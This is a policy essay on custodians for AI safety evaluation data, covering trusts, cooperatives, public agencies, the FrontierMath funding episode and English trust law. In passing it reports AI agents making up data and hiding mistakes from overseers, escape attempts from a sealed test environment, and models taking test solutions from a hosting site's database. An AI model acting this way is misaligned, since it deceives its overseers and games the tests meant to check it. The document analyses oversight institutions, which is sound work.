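# Who should hold AI safety evaluation data: trusts, cooperatives and public agencies as neutral custodians

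## The three kinds of record and who holds them now

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. For example, it might test whether a model can break into a computer network, would help a novice make a poison, or gets around the limits its operators have set. Developers, the companies that build AI models, run these tests before release and often afterwards. Universities, specialist non-profit groups and a few government institutes also run them.

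Each test produces several records. ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill from May 2026, is a fairly typical example, as described in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Researchers at four institutions made 898 tasks from real flaws in widely used software, and a model passes a task by turning a known flaw into a working attack. The tasks provide a set of questions and an answer key. Running a model through them produces logs, which record step by step what the model tried. The scores are drawn from the logs, with 157 successes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The written report comes last, and for many tests it is all that the public sees.

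Everyone who has a use for these records is someone the others have reason to distrust. A developer that keeps its own results can publish only the flattering ones. A regulator that receives reports of failures can fine the people who sent them, and a company that obtains a test's answer key can train its model on it. A custodian is meant to address this distrust by holding data that others deposit and deciding, under stated rules, who may use it. No custodian yet covers the frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. Evaluation results, incident reports and secret test sets need quite different treatment, so the most suitable kind of custodian depends on the record.

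### What each record needs

Evaluation results are most useful when readers can compare them. A score of 157 successes out of 898 is hard to interpret without knowing that, in the same trial, GPT-5.4 had 54 successes and each of the remaining systems had fewer than 15. Pooled results (scores, logs and reports from several developers or evaluators, in comparable form) should therefore circulate, with enough detail for outsiders to check them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can interpret a developer's figure properly only if they know how the developer got it, for instance whether it tested a specially tuned variant of the model. The paper adds that steady outside access makes it harder for a developer to cherry-pick its best runs.

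According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), at the start of 2025 developers vouched for their models using internal tests that they did not release in reproducible form, so neither governments nor independent researchers could confirm the results. However, publishing logs and settings in full can expose trade secrets, and a description of how testers got round a safeguard helps anyone else who wants to do the same.

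Incident reports have to be confidential at first, with the lessons made public later. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes companies' reluctance to report either to tort law, under which people who have been harmed can sue for damages. If a company writes an honest, detailed account of what its product did and why, a court can order the company to hand it over, and the plaintiff can use it as evidence. McGregor cites a case about social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, while roughly two thousand other suits waited on the outcome. The companies best able to explain AI failures thus have the strongest reason to leave them undocumented, or to record them under milder names such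 as user complaints and bug reports.

Companies still disclose some incidents despite the risk of liability. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six from the previous six months, including cases where AI agents made up data and hid mistakes from the people in charge, and it published a framework for reporting more (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But OpenAI decided what to disclose and when.

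Test sets are the odd case, since exposure ruins them. A held-out test set is a collection of questions and answers that its keeper withholds so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. If the material leaks into training, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well from memory. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the problem into a formula. The power of test item $j$ to tell one leading model from another is

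$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $c_t$ is the capability of the best models at time $t$, and $z_j$ is the item's exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ peaks where difficulty matches capability, because a question that every model answers, or every model fails, separates nobody. An item of the right difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its power. Exposure covers more than leaks: it also rises when developers tune a model to a test's format or scoring rule, which they can do without having seen the secret questions.

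The formula is a modelling assumption, not a measurement, but it separates two ways a test can stop working. Secrecy keeps $z_j$ low but doesn't affect $\theta_j - c_t$, so once the questions are too easy for models, the test stops working however few people have read it. This happened to SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, on which models passed the human level within eighteen months of its introduction. Whoever keeps test sets therefore also has to commission new ones. Esposito and Zhang expect each new question to cost more as models improve, because fewer experts will be able to write one that is hard enough.

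| Record | Developers want | Regulators want | Researchers want | Where these conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled results | Comparison with rivals, without giving away methods | Comparable figures that they can check, ideally before release | Full logs and settings, to rerun the tests | How much detail leaves the developer |
| Incident reports | Lessons from others' failures, and no use of their own reports in court | Prompt reports that name the company | Many cases, with causes, to find patterns | Candour against accountability |
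| Held-out test sets | Fair marking, and some notice of what the test covers | A score that nobody could rehearse | Sight of the questions, to judge their quality | Checking the test against keeping it secret |

Some of these conflicts allow a compromise. A developer might let a regulator read its logs if rivals see only the scores. Compromise is harder with test sets, since every researcher who reads the questions to judge their quality could leak them. Esposito and Zhang would keep the live questions closed but open up the procedures around them, so that outsiders could judge the method but not the questions. A developer's own wishes can also conflict, since any company would like to read its rivals' incident reports without filing any itself.

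### Who holds the records at the end of 2026

Developers hold most of the material. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026 in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these incidents were still unpublished. There are reasons to treat the number cautiously. The sources are anonymous, some incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, failed attempts count as well as successful ones, and most have caused no known harm. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate produces many incidents. Developers publish some of this material in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported escape attempts in 1.5% of runs in a sealed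 test environment, in experiments where the task had no other solution. The card gives the percentage but not the logs, which Anthropic holds.

Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, hold the records of their own tests, and these records tend to be limited. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who can often query a model but cannot inspect its inner workings, and who get days with it instead of weeks. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator that works for several of them could carry know-how from one to another. Researchers with no such arrangement were worse off. When Stanford HAI reviewed seven developers in early 2025, none fully protected independent safety testing, and terms of service left testers open to bans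 or even legal action.

The UK institute perhaps comes closest to holding pooled results. OpenAI (2026) reproduces one of its charts, which compares frontier models with open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) on simulated computer networks. The comparison works because the institute ran the tests itself, which is different from collecting results that others produced. Public authorities receive reports of only the most serious incidents, under laws in the European Union and California.

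Test questions and answers are more scattered. Benchmark makers, often university groups, write them and keep the originals, but they can rarely work alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave feedback on ExploitGym and helped to run it on their own models, so the companies being tested also handled the test. Other copies are on commercial hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

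The best-known public collection of incidents is the AI Incident Database. McGregor began work on it in late 2018, at first with help from the Partnership on AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit, now runs it, with three voting board members and engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, on whom it relies. By late September 2026 the database's numbering had reached 1,697 for incidents and 7,977 for reports about them, though the number of live entries may differ. A 2025 trade-press article, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, gave the total as 1,140 incidents. The database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom the site credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor.

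Anyone may submit an incident, and the editors work from published reports, mostly journalism. The collection therefore reflects what reporters noticed and what editors looked for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that exists because Atherton had decided to work back through the local press there. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the same incidents, includes a similar warning about bias in voluntary reporting. In Atherton's grouping, 27 of the 148 incidents concern scams and impersonation and 25 concern political influence, compared with 11 for AI agents and cybersecurity. Near misses in a developer's own tests, the kind that Mills describes, can enter the database only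 if somebody makes them public first.

Two other collections fill part of the gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor that listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. That is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's figure, but the monitor's count includes hazards, and it too draws on news articles. MITRE, an American non-profit, opened a site in April 2025 where companies can report in confidence. This comes closer to what incident reports need, but the site concentrates on malicious acts, such as tampering with a model, rather than on models that misbehave with no attacker involved.

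McGregor had hoped for a federation of companies and governments that would each collect and share incidents. After eight years, by McGregor's own account, it has not materialised as hoped. Meanwhile, the Responsible AI Collaborative has sought steady funding from firms that sell compliance services, offering them early access to incident data and direct input into the database's development.

### Custodian, evaluator, auditor, regulator

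A custodian has a narrower job than most of these organisations. It receives data from a depositor (a developer, an evaluator or a user) and must act in the interest of a beneficiary, who may be someone else. When a developer reports a near miss, it is the depositor, but the beneficiaries include its rivals' customers.

An evaluator runs tests, an auditor checks claims (for example, whether a developer ran the tests described in its system card), and a regulator enforces rules. One organisation can do several jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, already runs tests and keeps the results. But combining jobs has drawbacks. An evaluator that kept other evaluators' results would control evidence of its own accuracy, and a regulator that stored near-miss reports could use them for enforcement.

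The hard part of being a custodian of confidential reports or secret test sets is deciding who may see them. A hosting site generally leaves that decision to the customer who uploads the data, so storage alone does not make it a custodian. The AI Incident Database judges what counts as an incident, but it publishes what it accepts, so it has little need to decide who may see it.

Three legal forms are the main candidates. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, for stated beneficiaries or purposes, though some bodies that use the name are not trusts in law. In a data cooperative, the members who contribute or use the data own and govern the organization. A public agency is a government body whose powers and duties over data come from statute or executive order.

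## What neutrality means and how it differs from independence

People who call for a "neutral" custodian usually want several things, and a body can have some without the rest. Neutrality, in the narrow sense, means having no stake in what the data show about any party. Independence means freedom from control by an interested party, whether through money, appointments, contracts or law. Impartial conduct means treating every depositor and user by the same rules in practice. Separation from enforcement means having no power to punish depositors.

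A body that stores near-miss reports could have any one of these four properties without the other three. A records office in a government ministry would be neutral if its staff gained nothing from what the reports reveal, even if the minister could dismiss its head and the office answered favoured companies first and fined companies that filed late. A certification body with a large endowment may be independent, yet own shares in one developer, process that developer's requests faster and withdraw its rivals' certificates. A licensing office that depends on one developer's fees, and whose director owns shares in that developer, can still handle every report by the same rule while keeping its power to revoke licences. A developer's own subsidiary has no power to punish anyone, but it has none of the other three properties.

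In July 2025 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, tested xAI's model Grok 4 on very hard mathematics problems. xAI, which had the most at stake in the score, paid for the test and supplied computing credits. Epoch states in the notes to its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control. It published a score of 2%. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch's procedure generally counted those as wrong answers, but for two Google models it retried failed requests at least ten times, so if anything it treated xAI more harshly than Google.

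The distinction matters because each missing property needs a different remedy. A custodian can sell its shares or find more funders before it opens, but it can demonstrate impartial conduct only through a track record, which a new custodian doesn't have. A developer deciding whether to give a new custodian an embarrassing report therefore has to judge it by the other three properties.

### The case for a custodian that is neither developer nor enforcer

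The usual argument has three premises:

1. Depositors hold back whatever the custodian might use against them.
2. Users distrust data that an interested party has selected.
3. A pool of data is useful only if depositors fill it and users rely on it.

If all three hold, a custodian that also enforced rules would lose its depositors, and one that also developed AI would lose its users, so the custodian should do neither. This is roughly why US pilots send their confidential reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator.

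Fear of punishment probably does affect what companies write down. In *Independent Evaluations*, NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, suggested that pressure to open up to outsiders may work against rigorous self-examination, though this is more an opinion than a finding. McGregor's account of why companies are reluctant to report is better evidence, but the threat there comes from private plaintiffs. A custodian with no power to fine anyone could still receive a court order for its files, so separating it from enforcement removes only part of the reason to hold back. Separation also does little for test sets, because people who hand over secret test questions worry about who will read them rather than about being fined.

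The claim about users needs weakening. People discount figures from interested parties, such as the escape rate in Anthropic's system card, but still use them because they often have nothing better. NTIA similarly says only that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. Developers are also not the only interested parties. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* lists shares in an AI company, bonuses linked to its financial performance, and heavy reliance on its contracts among the things that can compromise an assessor, and each would give a custodian a stake too. If users distrust interested parties in general, the argument counts against a trade association or an AI investor as well as a developer.

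Whether a pool needs both groups depends on the type of record. Near-miss reports need both, because often only the developer knows that a near miss happened. But the UK AI Security Institute compares models by testing them itself, so it has no depositors that it could lose, and the AI Incident Database can rely on press reports. A regulator could also use results that nobody else sees. The argument is therefore strongest for near-miss reports. For secret test sets, only the part about developers matters much.

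The main objection to a custodian without enforcement powers is that it cannot make anyone deposit data, so developers could ignore it or send only data that makes them look good. But a separate law can require deposits, and a regulator or court can penalise companies that refuse, while the custodian only receives the data and looks after it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparable division of labour for bodies that check AI systems. Legislators and standards bodies would set the requirements, evaluators would apply them, and another body would supervise the evaluators. Regulators and courts would treat the evaluators' findings as evidence and decide what follows from them. The law would require companies to share the information evaluators need, and an arbitrator would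 settle disputes over access. Evaluators could also report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. A custodian could adapt this idea by publishing a list of who has deposited what.

Several parts of this design, such as the body that would supervise the evaluators, do not exist yet or have no mandate for the work, and only some of the design applies to custodians. Kalkar and colleagues would give regulators and courts the full findings. If a custodian of near-miss reports did the same, enforcers could still use the reports against the developers who filed them. The law that compels the deposit would therefore also have to limit what an enforcer may see or use. Even then, it would be easier to make developers file reports than to make those reports candid. A regulator can check whether a developer has filed the results of a scheduled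 test, and serious incidents tend to come to light anyway. But if only three engineers noticed a near miss, nobody outside the company would know that a report was missing.

### FrontierMath

The problems that Grok 4 did badly on come from FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024 as a collection of new, unpublished questions. Much of its appeal was that keeping the questions secret guarded against contamination. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The public did not learn that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until 20 December, when OpenAI announced its model o3 with a score of just over 25%. The headline of Meyer's (2025) *Fortune* article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, comes from the AI critic Gary Marcus's description of the o3 presentation.

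Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in December, in a single line of thanks in a new version of its paper. A contractor on the project gave a fuller account in January 2025, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors, in case the questions leaked. According to the contractor, many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying.

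Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nat Friedman had funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders for the full project before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finishing that set, and OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch, and OpenAI answered before the o3 announcement.

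Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments under the contractor's post and explained that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funder or the funder's access to the data. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but not why many were not told that a company was involved. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some mathematicians about a lab's funding, but not systematically, and called this a mistake.

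Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out portion already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. Montti reported that Glazer also promised a test in which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the problems, but under Epoch's published terms, OpenAI would see the questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was no real holdout, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them and its rivals cannot. He is right about the loophole but offers no evidence that OpenAI used it.

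Epoch tested the released o3 model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to the trade-press article *Nobody's Perfect*, although Romer had also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment. The test used 290 problems, not just the 50 held-out ones, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's access had helped. The gap between 10% and 25% does not show that anyone cheated, either. Epoch thought OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

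Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Commenters under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that OpenAI could keep this promise and still have a large advantage. A company that holds a test can run it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on any of the questions. Esposito and Zhang would count this use of the test as exposure.

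Of the four properties, independence failed first, because OpenAI owned the questions and could decide what Epoch disclosed. That led to a failure of impartial conduct, since OpenAI had most of the questions and answers while its competitors had neither. The marking shows no sign of favouritism, as Epoch's own figure for o3 was less than half of OpenAI's. Neutrality is harder to judge. Epoch gained nothing directly from a high o3 score, but OpenAI was a customer that later commissioned harder problems, and Epoch would naturally want to keep it happy. Epoch was separate from enforcement because it had no power to punish anyone.

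Branford and Kraft (2026) judge the episode more harshly in *The Benchmark Trap*, arguing that such behaviour invalidates the idea of evaluation. They compare it with Meta's Llama 4, whose results Meta's former chief AI scientist admitted had been "fudged a little bit". The comparison is a stretch, because the admission about Llama 4 concerns the scores themselves, whereas the FrontierMath evidence shows a concealed advantage and leaves open whether it affected any score.

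Afterwards Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists its contracts with OpenAI and its work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's disclosure has therefore improved, but OpenAI still has privileged access. In June 2026 Epoch also corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, whose errors outsiders had little chance of catching. People still use the benchmark, and in 2026 Google DeepMind engaged Epoch to evaluate a mathematics system on it. This fits the weaker claim about distrust, that people discount doubtful data but keep using them.

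### Independence as a property of infrastructure

Epoch produced the problems, ran its own tests and published the scores, but OpenAI still had leverage over it because OpenAI owned the material. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how this can happen. It treats independence as a property more of the infrastructure an evaluator depends on than of the evaluator itself. This infrastructure includes computing power, access to models, test data and scoring tools, along with the funding and agreements that keep them available.

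The framework has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority (control over what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (control over the resources). Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including how long they last and who runs the models. Adequacy is whether the resources allow a rigorous test that suits the setting where people will use the AI. Independence depends on whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely and keep going without anyone else's approval.

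Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Where African teams had authority over the design but not the infrastructure, they were at most partly independent. Only two projects had a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to rent powerful chips, and SAfriSenti, a South African language project, used its institutions' hardware and some cloud services. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It also counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while the grant lasts, but counts company credits as only partly the evaluator's own. That seems reasonable, although grants also run out.

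The Kenyan case comes from joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, which has ten members, including Kenya (NAAIMES, 2026). In February 2025, Kenya annotated models' answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis for that language. It took on a larger role in July, when Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a test of AI agents and were listed as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used the leaders' tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself or having any right to repeat the test later.

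Public documents cannot show whether Kenya wanted a different role. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, so money does not fully explain why Kenya has none.

The framework suggests asking who could shut a custodian down. A custodian might have a board beyond reproach and still need a developer's servers to run a secret test on that developer's model, which means sending the developer the questions. Epoch AI avoided this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on another company's servers for data security, which was possible because anyone can download the model. Most leading models are closed, so evaluators can't do the same with them.

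### Shared staff, networks and views

A custodian could have its own money and servers and still hire its staff from the companies whose data it holds. Those staff may expect to return one day, and they may share their former colleagues' views about which dangers matter. The comments on FrontierMath contain a small example of how personal ties affect trust. One commenter, who had known Epoch's director for about ten years, was confident that the director had good intentions. Another replied that good intentions only change how long people take to give in to incentives.

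Rules on conflicts of interest can address some of this. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance. A custodian could add a waiting period before its staff take jobs with a depositor. Such rules work because shares, contracts and jobs leave records. Disclosure alone is weaker because it leaves the conflicting interest in place. Epoch, for instance, discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies.

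Opinions leave no such trail, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They themselves think evaluation concentrates too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms. A custodian whose staff all held the opposite view could skew its data without any dishonesty, through the incidents it classed as serious and the test sets it commissioned. Recusal would not help, because it would exclude the whole staff.

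The joint test of AI agents may offer an example. Its automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, a problem that could have happened without anyone having a financial interest. Adan and colleagues caution that they cannot show from their records that the division of authority caused it. But the people best placed to notice the problem had the least control over the scoring tools.

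Rules can make a slant easier to see. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators state their value judgements openly and keep a record that links each finding to its evidence. A custodian could do the same for its decisions about what to collect, and appoint board members who disagree about the risks. Banning everyone with ties to a developer would go further, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to read the logs. A second custodian with different staff might be a better check, since disagreements between the two would show in what they published. However, confidential reports could then leak from two places instead of one.

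## Fiduciary duty and the data trust

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another's benefit, without conflicts of interest or unauthorised profit. Neutrality and independence impose no such obligation, so a custodian can have both and still neglect the people it should serve. Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is why people who want a trustworthy custodian often propose a data trust. Most of the debate has been about English law. American states inherited the same kind of trust, though their rules differ in places.

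### How a trust works

A trust begins when a settlor gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for beneficiaries or for a purpose. The trustee is the legal owner and can license, lend or sell the property, but only to carry out the trust. A court can step in if the trustee does anything else. Suppose a university group put a held-out test set into trust. The group would be the settlor (and depositor), the organisation that kept the questions would be the trustee (and custodian), and a trust deed would name the beneficiaries and set the rules for access.

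Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, trace the legal trust to fourteenth-century England. Crusaders had put their land in someone else's name while they were away. The ordinary courts could not make that person give it back, but a separate court of equity could.

A trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty. It must keep its own interests from conflicting with theirs, treat them impartially and manage the property with care. It can charge for its work but can't keep unauthorised profits. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries had bought shares in a company, using information they had learned while acting for the trust. They had acted honestly and the trust had gained too, but the House of Lords still made them give up their profit, less an allowance for their work. A trustee of near-miss reports that sold consultancy based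 on what it had read could likewise have to give up its profit.

Ordinary negligence law is less demanding than fiduciary duty. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that it requires only reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, whereas a trust reverses the burden of proof, so trustees have to show that they acted loyally. Their claim about the burden of proof is rather broad, since a beneficiary who alleges only carelessness usually still has to prove it.

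A beneficiary who suspects a breach can ask the court to make the trustee explain what it has done, repay losses or hand over any profit it made from the breach. The court can also replace the trustee or forbid a disclosure before it happens. For secret data, the power to forbid disclosure matters most, because compensation can't make a leaked question secret again, but the beneficiary has to learn of the planned disclosure in time to ask for this.

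A leak from a data trust is also harder to remedy than the loss of land or money from an ordinary trust. If a trustee wrongly gives away a house, the beneficiaries can often recover it from whoever received it. *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts* (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2019) explains that a duty of confidence binds particular people, so third parties who later learn the information are generally free to use it. English courts are somewhat stricter than this suggests and can restrain a recipient who knows the information is confidential. But once test questions are on the open web, an order against one recipient achieves little.

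### Two things called a data trust

For the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, a data trust is a legal structure under which an independent party looks after data. The ODI says elsewhere that its data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow ideas from them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked with the ODI, describes a data trust as either an agreement among several parties or a separate company. CMS, another law firm, lists features the ODI expects, such as a clear purpose, a defined way of making decisions and sustainable funding. It adds that a framework of agreements can be enough, without fiduciary duties.

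A body can therefore call itself a data trust without owing anyone the loyalty described above. A developer has to read the founding documents to learn what protection it would get.

Delacroix and Lawrence want trusts in the full legal sense. Their starting point is that companies hold data on millions of people, none of whom can bargain alone. People would pool their rights under data protection law, such as the right to get a copy of their data or have it erased, and independent trustees would exercise those rights for them. In most cases the same people would be both settlors and beneficiaries. There would be many trusts with different policies, some favouring medical research and others privacy or income, and people could switch between them.

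Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal differs from one by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who would offer companies incentives to accept limited fiduciary duties towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company can't be wholly loyal to its users while it owes its shareholders as much profit as possible from the users' data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on prescriptions. The objection also applies well to AI safety, because a law that made developers fiduciaries for their users would still leave them holding evidence that could hurt their own sales.

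The bottom-up trust itself suits evaluation data less well. Its bargaining power comes from individuals' rights over their personal data, and most test scores, logs and near-miss reports are not personal data, so no group of users could threaten to withdraw them. Users who donate their own chatbot conversations are an exception. But Delacroix and Lawrence concede that European law lets people authorise a non-profit body to make complaints for them, but does not let them hand a trustee their rights to obtain, move or erase data. Legislators would have to change the law before a trustee could exercise those rights.

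Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats the trust as one option alongside cooperatives and arrangements based on companies or contracts. The institute is concerned that misuse of personal data has weakened public trust in data sharing. In *Data Trusts*, O'Hara (2019) argues that a data trust both constrains and liberates the organisations that use data. They accept limits beyond what the law requires, and in return they get access to more data because others regard them as trustworthy. This better explains why a developer might agree to a custodian's terms, since it doesn't depend on anyone's statutory rights, but it assumes that the custodian has something the developer wants.

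### Can a trustee hold data?

Two law firms and Queen Mary University of London prepared the Open Data Institute's *Data trusts*, a 2019 legal report. It concluded that data can't be the kind of property a trust needs, and that trust law was the wrong structure for data trusts.

The claim about property has some support. In *Oxford v Moss*, a case from the late 1970s, a student got hold of an examination paper before the exam, much as someone might obtain a leaked AI test. The court held that the confidential information in the paper was not property that could be stolen. More recently, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a new category of property for assets such as cryptocurrency. Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* explains that the commission did not expect pure information ever to qualify, because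 one person's use of it doesn't stop anyone else's, and thought ordinary digital files unlikely to qualify either. The new category became law in December 2025, but the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025) notes that the Act leaves the category's boundaries to the courts.

None of this rules out a data trust, because a trustee can hold rights over data without owning the data. In *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, on Oxford Law Blogs, the property lawyer Ben McFarlane compares this to a solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account. The solicitor has a right to payment from the bank, rather than particular banknotes, and holds that right on trust for the clients. Similarly, a trustee could hold a contractual right to use a database. The term "property" serves different purposes in different parts of the law, so a court may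 refuse to treat information as something a thief can take and still let a trustee hold rights to it. Delacroix and Lawrence reach the same conclusion, as do Lau and colleagues. The argument seems convincing, and it makes the 2025 Act matter less than one might expect.

A trustee could easily hold the copyright in a set of test questions, as trustees have long held copyrights. Copyright in a developer's logs is less certain, but the developer could promise the trustee continuing access by contract, and the trustee would hold the benefit of that promise on trust. McFarlane doubts that anyone can hold a mere freedom on trust, such as the freedom to walk down a street. So if a developer emailed its logs to a custodian and promised nothing, the custodian would be free to read them but might have no right that it could hold on trust.

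Lau and colleagues stress that sending a digital file creates a second copy on the recipient's computer, while the sender keeps the first. A benchmark maker that puts its test set into trust therefore still has the questions, as does anyone else it has given them to, and the trustee's duties don't bind any of them. A trust over FrontierMath would have done little while OpenAI kept its own copy of most of the material. The depositor would have to delete its copies or accept contractual limits on using them.

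### Public safety as a purpose

English law makes it awkward for an AI safety trust to serve the public. A private trust needs beneficiaries whom the court can identify, so that somebody can enforce it. In the 1980s an English court rejected a trust for the 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire as unworkable. A private trust for everyone who uses a chatbot would probably fail too.

Charitable trusts are exempt from the requirement to have identifiable beneficiaries, so they can pursue a purpose instead. Lau and colleagues note that useful research counts as charitable under the heading of education. They compare a charitable data trust to a library, which can open to everyone or only to chosen researchers. In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, the judge accepted research as charitable if the subject is useful, the public or an important part of it benefits, and the researchers share what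 they learn.

The last condition applies to the knowledge that the research produces, so a trustee could probably meet it by publishing scores and methods, even while keeping the live test questions secret. Developers could also make money from the published findings without disqualifying the trust. English courts accepted a publisher of law reports as a charity even though the reports help lawyers earn a living.

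The trust's other activities face stricter limits. It can pursue only charitable purposes, apart from incidental activities such as fundraising. Amnesty International's trust in *McGovern* failed because it also aimed to change governments' laws and policies, which English law treats as a political purpose. A custodian that campaigned for AI regulation would risk the same result, even if its research were sound.

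Charitable status also changes who can go to court to enforce the trust. The Attorney General, or a body such as the Charity Commission, enforces charitable trusts for the public. People who benefit in practice cannot. A user harmed by a model could not sue as a beneficiary if the trustee failed to publish a warning. A developer that had deposited confidential logs would need a separate contract to protect them.

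If the trust's purpose isn't charitable, McFarlane suggests setting it up under the law of a place that allows private purpose trusts, such as the Cayman Islands, and asking English courts to recognise it under an international convention. Some American states also allow these trusts, and Meta used a Delaware trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. An offshore trust for AI safety might be valid, but it would be a poor way to win public confidence.

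A company is easier to set up than a trust. It can own copyright, sign contracts and employ staff, and its board can include people from each group with a stake. However, Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* warns that directors must act in the company's interest, which may require them to put it before the public's. Founders can reduce this problem by writing a public purpose into the company's constitution or making it a charity. Lau and colleagues point out that a charitable company must use its assets for its charitable purpose, just as a charitable trustee must.

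A custodian that relies only on contracts can promise almost anything, including a quick reply to every access request, but it owes those promises to the other parties to the contract. The parties can usually agree to change the terms, and outsiders have little say. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI, for example, protected OpenAI rather than the people who relied on the benchmark.

The ODI's legal report also objected to trusts on the grounds that trustees are not allowed to benefit from the data, so commercial organisations would stay away. Lau and colleagues reply that a trustee can also be one of several beneficiaries, and that the deed can authorise payment. They are right about the law, but for AI safety it would be a mistake to make a frontier developer a trustee, because the trustee would no longer be neutral. Developers can instead be settlors or beneficiaries and leave the decisions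 to someone else.

### One test set and three requests

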